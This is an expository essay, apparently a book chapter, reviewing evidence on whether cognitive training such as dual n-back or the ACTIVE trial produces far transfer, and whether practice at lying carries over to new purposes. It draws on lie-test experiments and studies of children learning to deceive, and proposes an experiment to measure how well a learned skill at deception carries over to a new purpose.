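Chess and music may be inefficient ways to exercise the mind. Much of a violin lesson goes on fingering and posture, which put little strain on working memory. Designers of brain training try to exercise a general ability such as working memory directly, usually with a computer program that gets harder as the user improves. If any kind of practice can enlarge working memory, these programs should.

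### The n-back task

In the best-known exercise, the n-back task, a person hears a series of letters and responds whenever a letter matches the one n places earlier. If n is 2 and the letters are T, K, T, R, K, R, the person should respond to the second T and the second R, but not to the second K, which comes three places after the first. Each new letter changes which earlier letter matters, so the person must keep updating a short list in memory.

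In the dual version, a square appears somewhere on the screen with each letter, and the person tracks both series. *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training* (Redick, Shipstead and colleagues, 2013) describes a typical program. Each letter and square appear for half a second, and the person then has two and a half seconds to respond. After a block of 20 + n pairs, the program raises n by one if the person got more than 90% right on both series, and lowers it by one if accuracy fell below 70%. Twenty blocks take about half an hour.

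Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008), in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, reported that this exercise raised fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems without relying on earlier knowledge. As *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes the study, volunteers trained for about 25 minutes a day over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. Before and after training, they took a reasoning test that asked them to find the missing piece of a pattern of shapes. The trained groups improved more than untrained control groups, and those that trained for more days improved more. This was a striking claim of far transfer because remembering letters has little in common with completing a pattern.

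The idea that training working memory would improve reasoning was plausible because people with a large working memory tend to reason well. Redick and colleagues estimate that differences in one ability account for about half of the differences in the other. But they point out that the other half is unexplained, so someone's working memory could improve a good deal without any effect on their reasoning.

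### Attempts to repeat the result

Redick and colleagues found several weaknesses in the 2008 study. It combined four small experiments, with only 7 to 11 people in each group. The people who trained for 8 days took a different reasoning test from the rest, and the 19-day groups had 20 minutes for their test while the 12- and 17-day groups had 10. Reasoning improved only in the two experiments with the longest training. This fits the claim about longer training, but those two experiments also differed from the others in other ways. In a 2010 follow-up with larger groups, Jaeggi and colleagues found that the trained group gained 0.98 standard deviations on one reasoning test and the control group gained 0.10. On a second test the gains were 0.49 and 0.29, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

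In their own experiment, Redick and colleagues had 24 young adults practise the dual n-back task for 20 sessions. Another 29 practised finding a letter F among Es and Ts and reporting which way it faced. This task also got harder as people improved, but earlier research had found that skill at it doesn't depend on working memory. Another 20 did no training. Before, halfway through and after the training, all three groups took 17 tests, including eight of reasoning, three of multitasking and two of working memory.

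Of the 24 people who trained on the n-back task, 22 reached a higher n in the last session than in the first. But the n-back group did not improve significantly more than the other groups on any of the 17 tests, even compared with the group that had done nothing. Three of the reasoning tests were too easy to show much improvement, but leaving them out did not change the result.

Ten of the 23 participants in the n-back group nevertheless said the study had changed how they carried out their daily activities, compared with five of 49 in the other two groups. One thought it had become easier to memorise orders at work. The experimenters had not even told the n-back group that they were in a training study. Their reports suggested more benefit from brain training than their test results did.

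*Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* reports that 20 sessions of dual n-back training improved young adults' performance on the task for at least six months, but did not improve their reasoning, reading or other memory scores. In *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, people aged 18 to 40 who trained online for six weeks did no better on tests of working memory or reasoning than people who practised a speed task or did nothing.

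### What happens when researchers pool the studies

An experiment with 24 trainees can rule out a large benefit but not a small one. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) calculate in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* that an experiment needs about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.3 standard deviations. The typical group in the studies they examined had about 20 people.

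Small studies also make publication bias worse. With 20 people in each group, the groups' final scores must differ by about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true benefit is 0.2 standard deviations and journals publish only significant gains, every published study will overstate it at least threefold.

Jacky Au, Jaeggi and others pooled the n-back studies of healthy adults in 2015 and found an average gain in fluid intelligence of 0.24 standard deviations. *Reliable gains?* argues that these studies were too small to detect such gains reliably. A more damaging objection, which Sala and colleagues attribute to Michael Dougherty and others, is that the benefit disappears in studies with active control groups.

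An earlier analysis by Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme shows how an average can hide this difference. Redick and colleagues report that it combined 22 comparisons of working-memory training and found an average gain of 0.19 in nonverbal ability. The average was 0.38 in the 12 comparisons with an untreated control group and 0.00 in the 10 where the control group also did some activity.

Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme extended this work in 2016, and again found that trained people improved on similar memory tasks but hardly at all on anything else. Sala and colleagues then ran a second-order meta-analysis, which combines the results of other meta-analyses. They used parts of the 2016 analysis and several of their own, covering 332 samples and 21,968 people in all. The table gives their results for working-memory training. Near transfer here means improvement on other memory tasks, and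 far transfer means improvement in abilities such as reasoning, language and speed. The "strict" columns include only studies with active control groups and adjust for publication bias.

| People trained | Near transfer, all studies | Near transfer, strict | Far transfer, all studies | Far transfer, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children without learning disabilities | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
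| Children with learning disabilities | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Adults | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Older adults | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Overall | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Restricting the analysis to active control groups lowers the overall near effect from 0.30 to 0.24 and the far effect from 0.12 to 0.03. The two drops are similar in size, but the second removes most of the far effect because that effect was already small.

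To correct for publication bias, Sala and colleagues mainly compared small studies with large ones. If small studies report larger benefits, the most likely reason is that small studies that found no benefit went unpublished. A researcher can draw a line through the results, from the least precise study to the most precise, and extend it to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. Where such an estimate gave no good evidence of a benefit, Sala and colleagues generally took whichever estimate was closest to zero. This rule arguably favours their conclusion, and they admit that the choice is partly arbitrary. But it makes little difference to the far-transfer results, because the average benefit with active control groups was only 0.03 before any correction.

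Second-order meta-analysis also tests whether some programmes work and others don't. With all studies included, the average far-transfer effects for the four groups of people differ no more than they would by chance. The same was true after Sala and colleagues added video games, games that combine mental and physical exercise, and the chess and music lessons. The strict average for all of these together was 0.00. Gobet and Sala warn that apparent differences between programmes may be due to sampling error. Aksayli, Sala and Gobet (2019), in *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, reviewed 50 studies of this commercial programme and found that its benefits for abilities such as attention were close to zero.

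Sala and colleagues counted only gains measured immediately after training, so they could have missed a benefit that took years to appear. Some programmes could also help some people even when the average effect is zero. Sala and colleagues accept that training might benefit some special groups, such as cancer survivors.

### Better scores without more capacity

These people did get better at memory tasks they had not practised. Such near transfer can happen when people learn techniques. Anders Ericsson and William Chase, who had earlier studied the chess players, followed a student who practised repeating strings of digits. Over many months his span grew from about seven digits to about eighty. He was a keen runner and had learned to remember groups of digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a fast time for a mile. When the experimenters gave him letters instead,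 he could remember about six.

He had learned to group digits into familiar units, much as a chess master groups pieces into chunks. If practice had enlarged his memory, he would have been able to remember more letters too.

The most successful n-back trainee in the study by Redick and colleagues also described using such techniques, grouping the items in threes and imagining each letter inside its square. This trainee reached n = 10, while another never got past 4. Techniques can't be the whole explanation, though, because less successful trainees reported similar ones.

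Sala and colleagues think that near transfer in general is probably improved skill at a type of task, not an increase in capacity. They argue that people with a larger working memory do better at reasoning, at school and at work, so if training had enlarged it, some of those things should have improved. But training might enlarge working memory without improving reasoning, if reasoning depends on something else that merely tends to accompany a larger working memory. *Working memory training in typically developing children*, by Sala and Gobet, provides separate evidence that trainees learn a type of task. It found that children's gains were proportional to the similarity between the training and the test, as Thorndike would have expected. Which explanation is right makes little difference to someone who hopes that training will make them cleverer.

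### People who improve more

Supporters of n-back training reply that it works for those who get good at it. *How to build better memory training games* cites studies in which people's fluid intelligence improved more if they trained longer or reached a higher level on the task. In one of these studies, Jaeggi and colleagues found that whether a child's reasoning improved depended on how much the child improved on the task.

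This would explain why results vary between studies. But researchers can't randomly assign children to improve, and those who improve most may be more motivated or quicker to learn any on-screen puzzle. Such children might have gained more on the reasoning test even without the training. The reply also fits poorly with the averages. If training helped those who got good at it and did nothing for the rest, the trained group should still do somewhat better on average than an active control group. A strict average of almost zero leaves room for only a small benefit, or a benefit to very few people.

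### The ACTIVE trial

The most encouraging evidence for brain training comes from the ACTIVE trial (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly). Starting in 1998, researchers randomly assigned 2,802 Americans aged 65 and over to one of three kinds of training or to no training. The memory group learned techniques for remembering things like word lists. The reasoning group practised finding the pattern in a series. The speed group practised locating objects that appeared on a screen for shorter and shorter times. Training lasted up to ten sessions, each a little over an hour.

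In this large randomised trial, each kind of training improved only the general ability it targeted. Immediately after training, the effect size was 1.46 for speed training on tests of speed, 0.48 for reasoning training on reasoning and 0.26 for memory training on memory. None of the three had an effect larger than 0.05 on either of the other two abilities.

The long-term results were better than the n-back studies would suggest. Rebok, Ball and colleagues (2014), in *ACTIVE Ten-Year Effects on Cognition and Functioning*, found that the reasoning and speed groups still outperformed the control group on tests of the abilities they had trained ten years earlier. All three trained groups also reported less decline in everyday tasks than the control group did. The memory group reported this benefit even though it no longer had an advantage in memory, so better memory can't explain it. People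 who knew they had received training may have rated themselves more favourably, as the n-back trainees seem to have done.

*Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (Coe, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who had speed training were at fault in fewer car collisions over the following six years. This result is harder to attribute to expectation. It looks like transfer through shared elements, since drivers also have to notice things quickly at the edge of vision while attending to something else.

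Coe and colleagues also followed 2,021 of the participants through medical insurance records for 20 years. The table shows how many were diagnosed with dementia. The hazard ratio is the rate of new diagnoses in each group divided by the rate in the control group, so 0.75 means three quarters of the control group's rate. The researchers randomly chose who would get extra "booster" sessions, one and three years after the training, from among the people who had completed at least eight of the first ten sessions.

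| Group | Diagnosed with dementia | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 48.7% | – |
| Memory training | 44.8% | 0.85 (0.70 to 1.02) |
| Reasoning training | 44.4% | 0.88 (0.73 to 1.07) |
| Speed training | 43.6% | 0.87 (0.72 to 1.05) |
| Speed training with boosters | 39.8% | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.95) |
| Speed training, eligible but no boosters | 45.8% | 1.01 (0.81 to 1.27) |

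Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence Up To 20 Years* (2026) highlighted the people who had speed training and boosters, the only group with a statistically significant result. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia*, the statistician Baptiste Leurent called the evidence questionable and pointed out that none of the three kinds of training had a significant effect when Coe and colleagues compared everyone assigned to it with the whole control group. The booster group excluded people who had dropped out of training early, perhaps because of poor health, while the control group still included people like them. The researchers also compared six subgroups with the control group without correcting for multiple comparisons. If training did nothing and the six comparisons were independent,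 there would be about a 26% chance of at least one looking significant.

Leurent's objection about dropouts doesn't apply to every comparison. Among people who had completed speed training, chance decided who got boosters, and those who did had a hazard ratio of 0.81 compared with those who didn't. The confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 1.00, which is borderline. This is some evidence that the boosters helped, but Coe and colleagues tested the same thing for memory and reasoning training and found nothing there, and their published plan for the analysis had not mentioned boosters. (They describe the omission as inadvertent. One of the researchers, Karlene Ball, owns stock in the company that now sells the speed training.)

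If the result is real, speed training may have succeeded because, as Coe and colleagues suggest, people practised a procedure that kept getting harder, whereas the memory and reasoning groups mostly learned strategies. That is nearly the reverse of what Anderson found with programmers, whose procedures stayed tied to one task while their factual knowledge transferred. Both findings could be right, because delaying a disease may not be transfer of learning. Repeated practice might protect the brain without teaching anything a person could use elsewhere. Keeping one's mental abilities for longer would be valuable, but the trial provides no evidence that the training improves them.

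### What school does to intelligence

School exercises the mind for far longer than any of these programmes, and it seems to raise scores on intelligence tests. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled the evidence in 2018 and estimated a gain of roughly one to five IQ points for each additional year of education. Sala and colleagues call this effect modest but relatively consistent, and argue that if years of demanding schoolwork do so little, nobody should expect much from a few weeks of training on a computer.

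The comparison is fair but limited. A gain of one to five points a year is not obviously small, especially if the gains add up over several years, and it is better than brain training has produced. Anyone who believes that practice can't raise general test scores has to explain this result.

One explanation is that school teaches many of the particular things that intelligence tests contain. Children learn words and arithmetic, and they get used to sitting still and working on unfamiliar problems within a time limit. This could raise a pupil's score by several points without changing the general ability the test is supposed to measure. Sala and colleagues cite earlier work by Ritchie and others as support for the theory of identical elements. The total score can't distinguish one general improvement from many particular ones, because both raise it in the same way.

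School is a poor model for poker. A poker player spends years on one game, whereas pupils spend years on a dozen subjects, with teachers who choose the material partly because it is useful elsewhere.

### A cleverer liar or a practised one

Again, we can only infer what this means for deception. Practice at lying could make people generally cleverer only by exercising abilities such as memory, attention and reasoning. Brain training exercises those abilities more directly and still fails to improve reasoning in general, so it would be surprising if bluffing did better. The woman who plays poker could come to feel sharper, as the n-back trainees did, and go into her interview with the auditor overconfident.

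The results are less informative about whether a liar can use the same methods for a new reason, because people in the far-transfer studies faced new tasks in which they had no use for what they had learned. The student who turned digits into running times would presumably have remembered a string of digits just as well to win a bet as to please an experimenter, although nobody seems to have tested this. Similarly, when the woman tells her husband that she worked late on Thursday, she might describe a real late evening from the year before, so that the details fit together and she can recall them if he asks again. This would work whether she was hiding his party or a poker game, but it would not help her remember which of forty invoices she had altered.

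## What practice at lying carries over to

A few researchers have had people practise lying itself, mostly by giving false answers to simple questions on a computer. Giving a false answer is only part of what a liar does, so we have to identify the parts of lying before we can say which ones these people practised.

### The parts of a lie

The psychologist Jeffrey Walczyk and others divide a deceptive answer into stages. In their early model, as *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* describes it, a question brings the truth to mind, usually automatically. The person then decides whether to lie and, if so, has to hold back the true answer and construct a coherent, plausible false one. Liars change the truth only slightly when they can, because this takes less effort and sounds more convincing.

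Walczyk later extended the model to cover high-stakes lies, in which the liar would probably lose something important by being honest. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* gives the example of a detective questioning a suspect about an alibi. The extended model includes a stage for acting sincere and takes account of theory of mind, the ability to understand what other people know, believe and want. *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior* places this ability at the start of the process, when the liar works out what the other person is trying to learn.

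In Walczyk's account, someone repeating an earlier lie remembers to lie rather than deciding to, and recalls the lie and adjusts it to the situation rather than constructing it. This seems to mean that someone who tells the same lie every week gets a lot of practice at recalling it and hardly any at inventing lies.

To see which parts of a lie depend on the liar's purpose, suppose the woman plays poker every Thursday, tells her husband she is working late, and saves her winnings for his surprise party. In May she gives up on the party and decides to keep the money, but she goes on playing and tells him the same story. He never hears about the party, so he has no new reason to be suspicious. The table splits her lie into six parts and gives an invented number of production rules for each.

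| Part of the lie | What changes in May | Rules she needs | Rules she has already practised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to lie | Her reasons for lying, and how bad she feels about it | 4 | 1 |
| Holding back the truth | Nothing: she still must not mention poker | 4 | 4 |
| Inventing a plausible account | Nothing: the story is the same | 10 | 10 |
| Tracking what he knows | Nothing | 8 | 8 |
| Controlling her demeanour | She has guilt to hide instead of excitement | 6 | 4 |
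| Staying consistent later | The lie no longer ends on the day of the party | 8 | 7 |
| Total | | 40 | 34 |

By the overlap formula, her earlier practice should save her 34/40, or 85%, of the learning the new lie requires. If we leave out deciding to lie, which is more a matter of willingness than skill, the figure is 33/36, or 92%. The figure was 20% in the earlier invented example of her letter to the auditor.

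The formula predicts how much learning she saves, not how often her husband will believe her. She may tell the story perfectly but still give herself away by looking guilty. In that case, the two missing rules for demeanour matter more than all the others.

### Practising a false answer

In the Sheffield lie test, a computer shows people yes-or-no questions, and a colour indicates whether to answer truthfully or lie. People usually take longer and make more mistakes when they lie. Researchers treat the extra time as a measure of the extra mental effort that lying takes.

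Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to Lie*, gave this test to 42 students in Ghent, in three groups of 14. The students answered 72 questions about their day, such as whether they had drunk water or greeted a police officer. At first, everyone lied half the time. During the training stage that followed, one group always lied on 36 of the questions, another always answered them truthfully, and the third kept lying half the time. On the other 36, all three groups kept lying half the time. Finally, everyone lied half the time on all 72 questions.

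The table shows the average cost of lying in milliseconds.

| Group | Training questions, before | Training questions, after | Other questions, before | Other questions, during training | Other questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent liars | 111 | 24 | 222 | 53 | 180 |
| Half lies, half truths | 226 | 131 | 148 | 145 | 171 |
| Frequent truth-tellers | 189 | 269 | 163 | 239 | 127 |

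During training, lying became easier for the frequent liars even on questions they didn't always lie about. The extra time they took to lie on those questions fell from 222 to 53 milliseconds, then rose to 180 after the training ended. On the questions they had always lied about, it was only 24 milliseconds afterwards. Van Bockstaele and colleagues concluded that a little practice makes particular lies easier, and that the benefit doesn't last for lies people haven't practised.

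Their figures support the second half of this conclusion better than the first. On the training questions, the extra time needed to lie fell by 87 milliseconds for the frequent liars, but by 95 for the group that lied half the time. The three groups differed after training partly because lying had become harder for the frequent truth-tellers. The frequent liars' accuracy did improve slightly more than the middle group's. But the extra time is measured against the time taken to tell the truth, so it can also shrink because people have become slower at telling the truth. And with 14 people in a group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit on the other questions, as the researchers acknowledge.

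Hu, Chen and Fu (2012), in *A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth?*, reported a larger improvement. They had 48 people in Jinhua, China, press one key for their own name, birth date and hometown, and another key for someone else's. To lie, people reversed the keys, pretending to be the other person. The researchers measured how much longer people took to lie than to tell the truth. One group then did an unrelated task, and its delay did not change. The researchers told a second group that slow answers could expose their lies and that they should speed up, and this instruction alone cut the delay from 112 to 63 milliseconds. A third group got the same instruction and 360 practice trials, and its delay fell from 109 to 16 milliseconds, which was no longer statistically significant.

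Hu and colleagues found that people can become very quick at a particular lie with practice, as an impostor might with a false date of birth. Because the experiment trained and tested people on the same names, dates and towns, it can't show whether they would be any quicker with a different lie.

Practice doesn't always help even with the practised task. In *Practice Effects, Workload, and Reaction Time in Deception*, Vendemia, Buzan and Green (2005) had people answer truthfully or deceptively about themselves in three sessions, and the extra time they took to lie stayed the same. Van Bockstaele and colleagues point out that lying led to fewer extra mistakes by the end. The participants also lied only half the time, so they practised telling the truth just as much.

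### Readiness to lie

Lying became easier on the other questions during training and then harder again, which is unusual for a newly learned skill. In *When deception becomes easy* (Van Bockstaele, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2015), some of the same researchers tested two explanations. One was that switching between lying and telling the truth slows people down, and frequent liars rarely have to switch in order to lie. The other was that people who lie most of the time keep the aim of lying in mind, so they are ready for the next lie.

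In an experiment with 121 students, the researchers kept the number of switches the same for everyone on the scored questions. Frequent liars then made 1.5 percentage points more errors when lying than when telling the truth, compared with 7.2 for frequent truth-tellers. However, the extra time for lying no longer differed significantly between the groups, so switching may explain much of the earlier result for speed. In a second experiment, with 68 people, a cue before some questions told people whether to lie on the next one. The cue reduced the difference between frequent liars and frequent truth-tellers, as expected if people without it had been failing to keep one of the two aims in mind.

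The second experiment suggests that part of the effect of frequent lying was a temporary readiness to lie. If this happens outside the laboratory, a person who has already told several lies in a conversation may find the next one easier, whatever it is for. But the woman's readiness to lie after a poker game on Thursday would not last until an interview the following Monday.

### What the computer tests leave out

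In these tests the experimenter tells people when to lie, so they don't practise deciding whether to. *Telling Lies* suggests that researchers have rarely studied this decision because it is much easier to instruct people to lie than to let them choose. There is also no listener to deceive, so people don't have to look sincere or keep track of what anyone knows. They barely have to invent anything, because the false answer to a yes-or-no question is the opposite of the true one. The people in these experiments therefore practised little besides holding back the truth.

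*Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs and Compulsive Nature*, a study of offenders, reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on a test when lying as when telling the truth. If offenders have had more practice at lying than most people, that practice hasn't made lying effortless for them. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they found lying easier than other people do.

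Some evidence comes from lies told to actual listeners. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* reports that Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found people worse at recognising a lie if the liar knew in advance that they would have to lie. In a study by Aldert Vrij and others, interviewers asked questions that liars had not expected, such as a request to draw the layout of a place. The liars struggled, and the answers were enough to classify 80% of liars and truth-tellers correctly. Preparation therefore seems to help with the questions a liar has prepared for. The woman may describe her late evening at the office fluently but struggle when her husband asks who else was there.

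In the doctoral thesis *My Mum was a cop…*, Kenrick (2023) examined whether skill at lying develops like other kinds of expertise. The four studies included in-person interviews and written lies online. Expert liars showed an effect of practice, but a lot of practice was not enough to make someone an expert. It also mattered whether people lied in a focused and strategic way. Kenrick describes skill at deception as dependent on the situation and says people get almost no feedback on their lies in everyday life.

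The lack of feedback may be one reason practice helps so little. When a guest praises a terrible dinner and the host smiles, the guest can't tell whether the host believed it or was being polite. Poker is unusual because a player whose bluff fails loses the pot immediately. So the poker player has had better conditions for learning than most liars, though the skill she learned was bluffing at cards.

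### From lying to other tasks and back

If practice at lying mainly trains people to hold back an automatic answer, some honest tasks should train that too. Mazzuca, Benassi and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects*, tested this with 64 students in Bologna. The students judged sentences such as "Bees produce ricotta", lying about half of them and telling the truth about the rest. They then did one of four things before taking the same test again. One group did a task that involved no deception. They saw squares on the left or right of a screen and had to press the key on the opposite side, overriding the urge to press the nearer one.

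| What students did between the two tests | Cost of lying before (ms) | Cost of lying after (ms) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed the key on the opposite side | 584 | 392 | 192 |
| Pressed the key on the same side | 543 | 476 | 67 |
| Pressed a key to match a colour | 591 | 452 | 139 |
| Waited five minutes | 539 | 418 | 121 |

Mazzuca and colleagues concluded that practice at pressing the opposite key had made lying easier. The fall after that practice was the only one of the four that was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that it was larger than the others. Students who merely waited had a fall of 121 milliseconds, so the training itself may have accounted for only about 70 milliseconds. The researchers also fitted a fuller statistical model that tested each interaction separately, and found no significant evidence that the training had changed how much longer it took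 to lie than to tell the truth.

If the benefit is real, it fits Taatgen's theory that people can reuse small steps of thinking that aren't tied to particular content. The students used the same two keys for the squares and for the lies, so the transfer was nearer than it may sound.

Transfer may also go from lying to other tasks. Mazzuca and colleagues describe an experiment in which Magda Osman and others had people practise deceptive answers and then take the Stroop task. Afterwards, they were quicker to name the ink colour of a word that spelled a different colour. But according to an abstract of Osman's work, everyone had practised both truthful and deceptive answers, in different orders, so the experiment did not compare them with people who had never practised lying.

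Both experiments concern the ability to suppress an obvious response, which a person can use as easily for honest purposes as for deceptive ones. The woman could use it to keep quiet about a party, a theft or a friend's medical diagnosis.

### People who look honest

Some people seem to be believed wherever they go. Frank and Ekman (2004), in *Appearing Truthful Generalizes Across Different Deception Situations*, tested this by filming the same men in two interrogations. Ommundsen (2004), in *Bli trodd på sitt «ærlige ansikt»* ("Being believed for one's 'honest face'"), describes the procedure. Half of the 40 men, aged 18 to 28, had the chance to take $50 from a waiting room and then had to deny it, while the other half left the money alone and truthfully denied taking it. A man who convinced the interrogator would get $50. One who failed expected to lose his pay and spend an hour in a small,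 cold room with unpleasant noise, although the researchers punished no one.

The men then had a second interview about a social issue on which they held a strong opinion, such as the death penalty. Those who had lied about the money had to argue for the opposite of what they believed, and the others gave their real opinion. This interview also carried a reward for being convincing and a punishment for failing.

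Separate groups of students watched the films and judged who was telling the truth. The men whom more students believed about the money were generally also the ones whom more students believed about the opinion. Frank and Ekman traced this to how the men's faces moved. Judgments based only on photographs, sound recordings or silhouettes showed no such consistency.

This is good evidence that demeanour can be convincing on more than one subject. It is weaker evidence of a general skill at lying, because half of the men were telling the truth, and someone with an open, relaxed face looks honest whether or not he is lying. The same 20 men also lied both times. If lying made them look even slightly less truthful, that alone would have made the two sets of judgments agree.

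The men also lied for the same purpose in both interviews, to get the money and avoid the cold room, while the subject of the lie changed. A test of whether practice at lying for one purpose helps with lying for another would have to keep the subject the same and change the purpose.

No one practised lying, either. Stable differences between people can exist without any transfer from practice. In an invented example, Anna convinces 70% of observers when she lies about a theft and 70% when she lies about her opinions, while Ben convinces 40% in both cases. They spend a month practising lies about thefts, which raises Anna to 80% and Ben to 50% on that subject but doesn't improve their lies about opinions. Anna still leads Ben by 30 points on both subjects, even though nothing has transferred. To detect transfer, an experimenter has to measure how people change after practice.

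Comparing frequent liars with other people has a similar problem. Kenrick grouped participants by how often they lied, but people who are naturally convincing may lie more often because it works for them.

### Teaching young children to deceive

Some children have not yet learned to deceive at about the age of three, so researchers can watch them learn. Neuroscience News' *Learning to Lie Has Cognitive Benefits* describes a 2018 experiment by Xiao Pan Ding, Kang Lee and others in which 42 Chinese children, averaging 40 months old, played a game on four consecutive days. The child hid a treat in one hand, an adult chose the hand the child indicated, and the child kept the treat if the adult chose wrong. None of the children could fool the adult at first, and the researchers taught a randomly chosen group how.

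Those children improved significantly on tests of theory of mind and of executive function, which includes self-control, but the control group did not. Ding and colleagues called this the first evidence that learning to deceive improves young children's thinking.

The result is surprising after so many failures of brain training, but some of this transfer may have been near. A child who points to the empty hand has to understand that the adult will believe something false, and many tests of theory of mind measure that same understanding. The child also has to resist pointing to the treat, much as one common test of self-control requires small children to say "night" instead of "day" when they see a picture of the sun. If Ding's tests were like these, the game let children practise skills very similar to the ones tested.

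The control group was better than most, because the children in it played the same game with an adult for the same number of days. But they had no lessons and presumably won much less often. Four days of winning popcorn might make a three-year-old more willing to cooperate with the next test. Teaching the control group something else and letting them win as often would have dealt with this problem. The sample was also small, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication.

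The study that comes closest to checking the 2018 experiment, by a team that included two of the same researchers, gives less support for transfer. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart. Children's lying predicted later growth in only one part of theory of mind, understanding how beliefs affect emotions, and did not predict growth in executive function. Self-control, however, predicted later lying. This suggests that children's lying depends on these abilities more than it develops them. But the researchers observed children's development without teaching them to lie, so their results don't refute Ding's.

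Experimental evidence also supports transfer from honest lessons to lying. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, three-year-olds who could not yet lie learned about mental states, such as what people know and think. They then began to deceive consistently, and the effect lasted for more than a month. Children who instead learned about physical concepts were significantly less inclined to lie.

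This evidence bears more directly than the computer tests do on whether skill at deception carries over to a new purpose. The lessons were not about deceiving anyone, yet the children used them to deceive. Switching from one deceptive purpose to another seems a smaller change than that. However, the children may have become more willing to deceive as well as more able, and they had learned a general understanding of other people, which is more widely useful than a practised lie.

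Children can also discover deception by themselves. Neuroscience News' *Watching Children Learn How to Lie* describes a study in which young children played a similar game for 10 days. Most lost every time at first, worked out how to deceive the experimenter within a few sessions, and did so consistently from then on. A few succeeded on the first day, and some were still losing at the end. The sudden change looks more like understanding a principle than gradually strengthening a habit. If the principle is that an adult will look where a child points, it should work just as well when the treat is for someone else.

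### An experiment that changes only the end

No experiment seems to have trained people to deceive for one purpose and tested them on another while keeping everything else the same. In 2021 Mazzuca and colleagues described the relation between deception and transfer as "still unexplored". Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues (2021) compared purposes by having four-year-olds plant a false belief either to compete with someone or to cooperate, but did not train them for one purpose and test them on the other.

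To fill the gap, an experimenter could have volunteers try to convince an interviewer that they spent an afternoon somewhere they did not. If the interviewer believes them, the experimenter pays $50, either to the volunteer or to a charity the volunteer cares about. The experimenter randomly assigns each volunteer to one of three groups. Volunteers in all three groups do 12 practice interviews over a month and find out after each one whether the interviewer believed them.

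- The same-end group practises lying to win money for the charity.
- The new-end group practises the same lie to win money for themselves.
- The control group practises telling the truth to equally sceptical interviewers, also for the charity.

The experimenter tells all the volunteers that the practice should make them more convincing, so that their expectations match. In the final test, everybody lies to a new interviewer to win money for the charity. Nobody chooses whether to lie, so the test measures skill rather than willingness. The interviewers don't know who is lying, and they also meet some people telling the truth. Each volunteer defends two false stories, the one the lying groups practised and a new one. The control group gets time to memorise both.

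We can then calculate portability from the share of interviewers who believe each group:

portability = (N − C) / (S − C)

N is the share for the new-end group, S for the same-end group and C for the control group. The numerator is what practice at lying adds when the end changes, and the denominator is what it adds when the end stays the same. The table gives some possible results.

| Control | Same end | New end | Portability | Meaning |
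|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 59% | 95% | The skill works almost equally well for a new end |
| 40% | 60% | 50% | 50% | Half of the benefit depends on the end |
| 40% | 60% | 40% | 0% | The skill works only for the end people practised |
| 40% | 60% | 35% | −25% | Practice for one end makes people worse at lying for another |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | Undefined | Practice at lying adds nothing, so there is nothing to carry over |

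Explaining the last result would require interviewing the groups before training. If all three had started at 25%, practice at answering sceptical questions would have helped everyone, and practice at lying would have added no further benefit.

Testing with two stories separates the effect of changing the end from the effect of changing the content. If the new-end group does as well as the same-end group on the old story, but neither beats the control group on the new one, both groups have learned a particular story that they can tell for any reason. The results from Ghent make this outcome fairly likely.

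The experiment should also run in reverse, with a final test in which everyone lies for their own money. Without that version, if people who practised for themselves did worse on the final test, it might only be because they had started to care less. Sala and colleagues calculated a figure of about 175 people per group, which would mean 525 people for three groups and 1,050 with the reverse version. With only 20 in each group, the new-end and same-end groups might not differ significantly even if half of the skill had failed to carry over.

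Adults are also less suitable subjects because they have been lying for many reasons since childhood, and a month of practice for one end can't undo what they already know about lying for other ends. Three-year-olds who can't yet deceive would give a cleaner test. An experimenter could teach them Ding's game over four days, with each child playing to win treats, and then test them on a version from *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, in which a child plays on behalf of another child who could not come. One comparison group would learn to deceive for the absent child from the start, and another would get equally enjoyable lessons in something else. The experimenter would have to ask every child to fool the adult, because a three-year-old who gives away the popcorn may know how to keep it but not care whether another child gets any.

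## Whether willingness to deceive carries over

Adults may also know how to deceive for a new purpose but choose not to. If the poker player lies to the auditor, poker may have made her better at lying, more willing to lie, both, or neither.

We can't tell from the number of successful lies whether people are more willing to lie or more skilled at it. In an invented example, 100 people who have never played poker get a chance to lie to an interviewer. Twenty of them lie, and the interviewer believes ten. Among 100 poker players, 20 lie successfully. The players may be more willing to lie, so that 40 tried and the interviewer believed half of them, as before. Or they may be more skilled, so that only 25 tried and the interviewer believed 80%.

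An experimenter can measure skill at lying by telling everyone to lie and counting the successes, and willingness to lie by leaving the choice open and counting the lies. Belot and van de Ven (2019) point out in *Is Dishonesty Persistent?* that perhaps only confident people want to lie, which makes it risky to judge skill from people who chose to.

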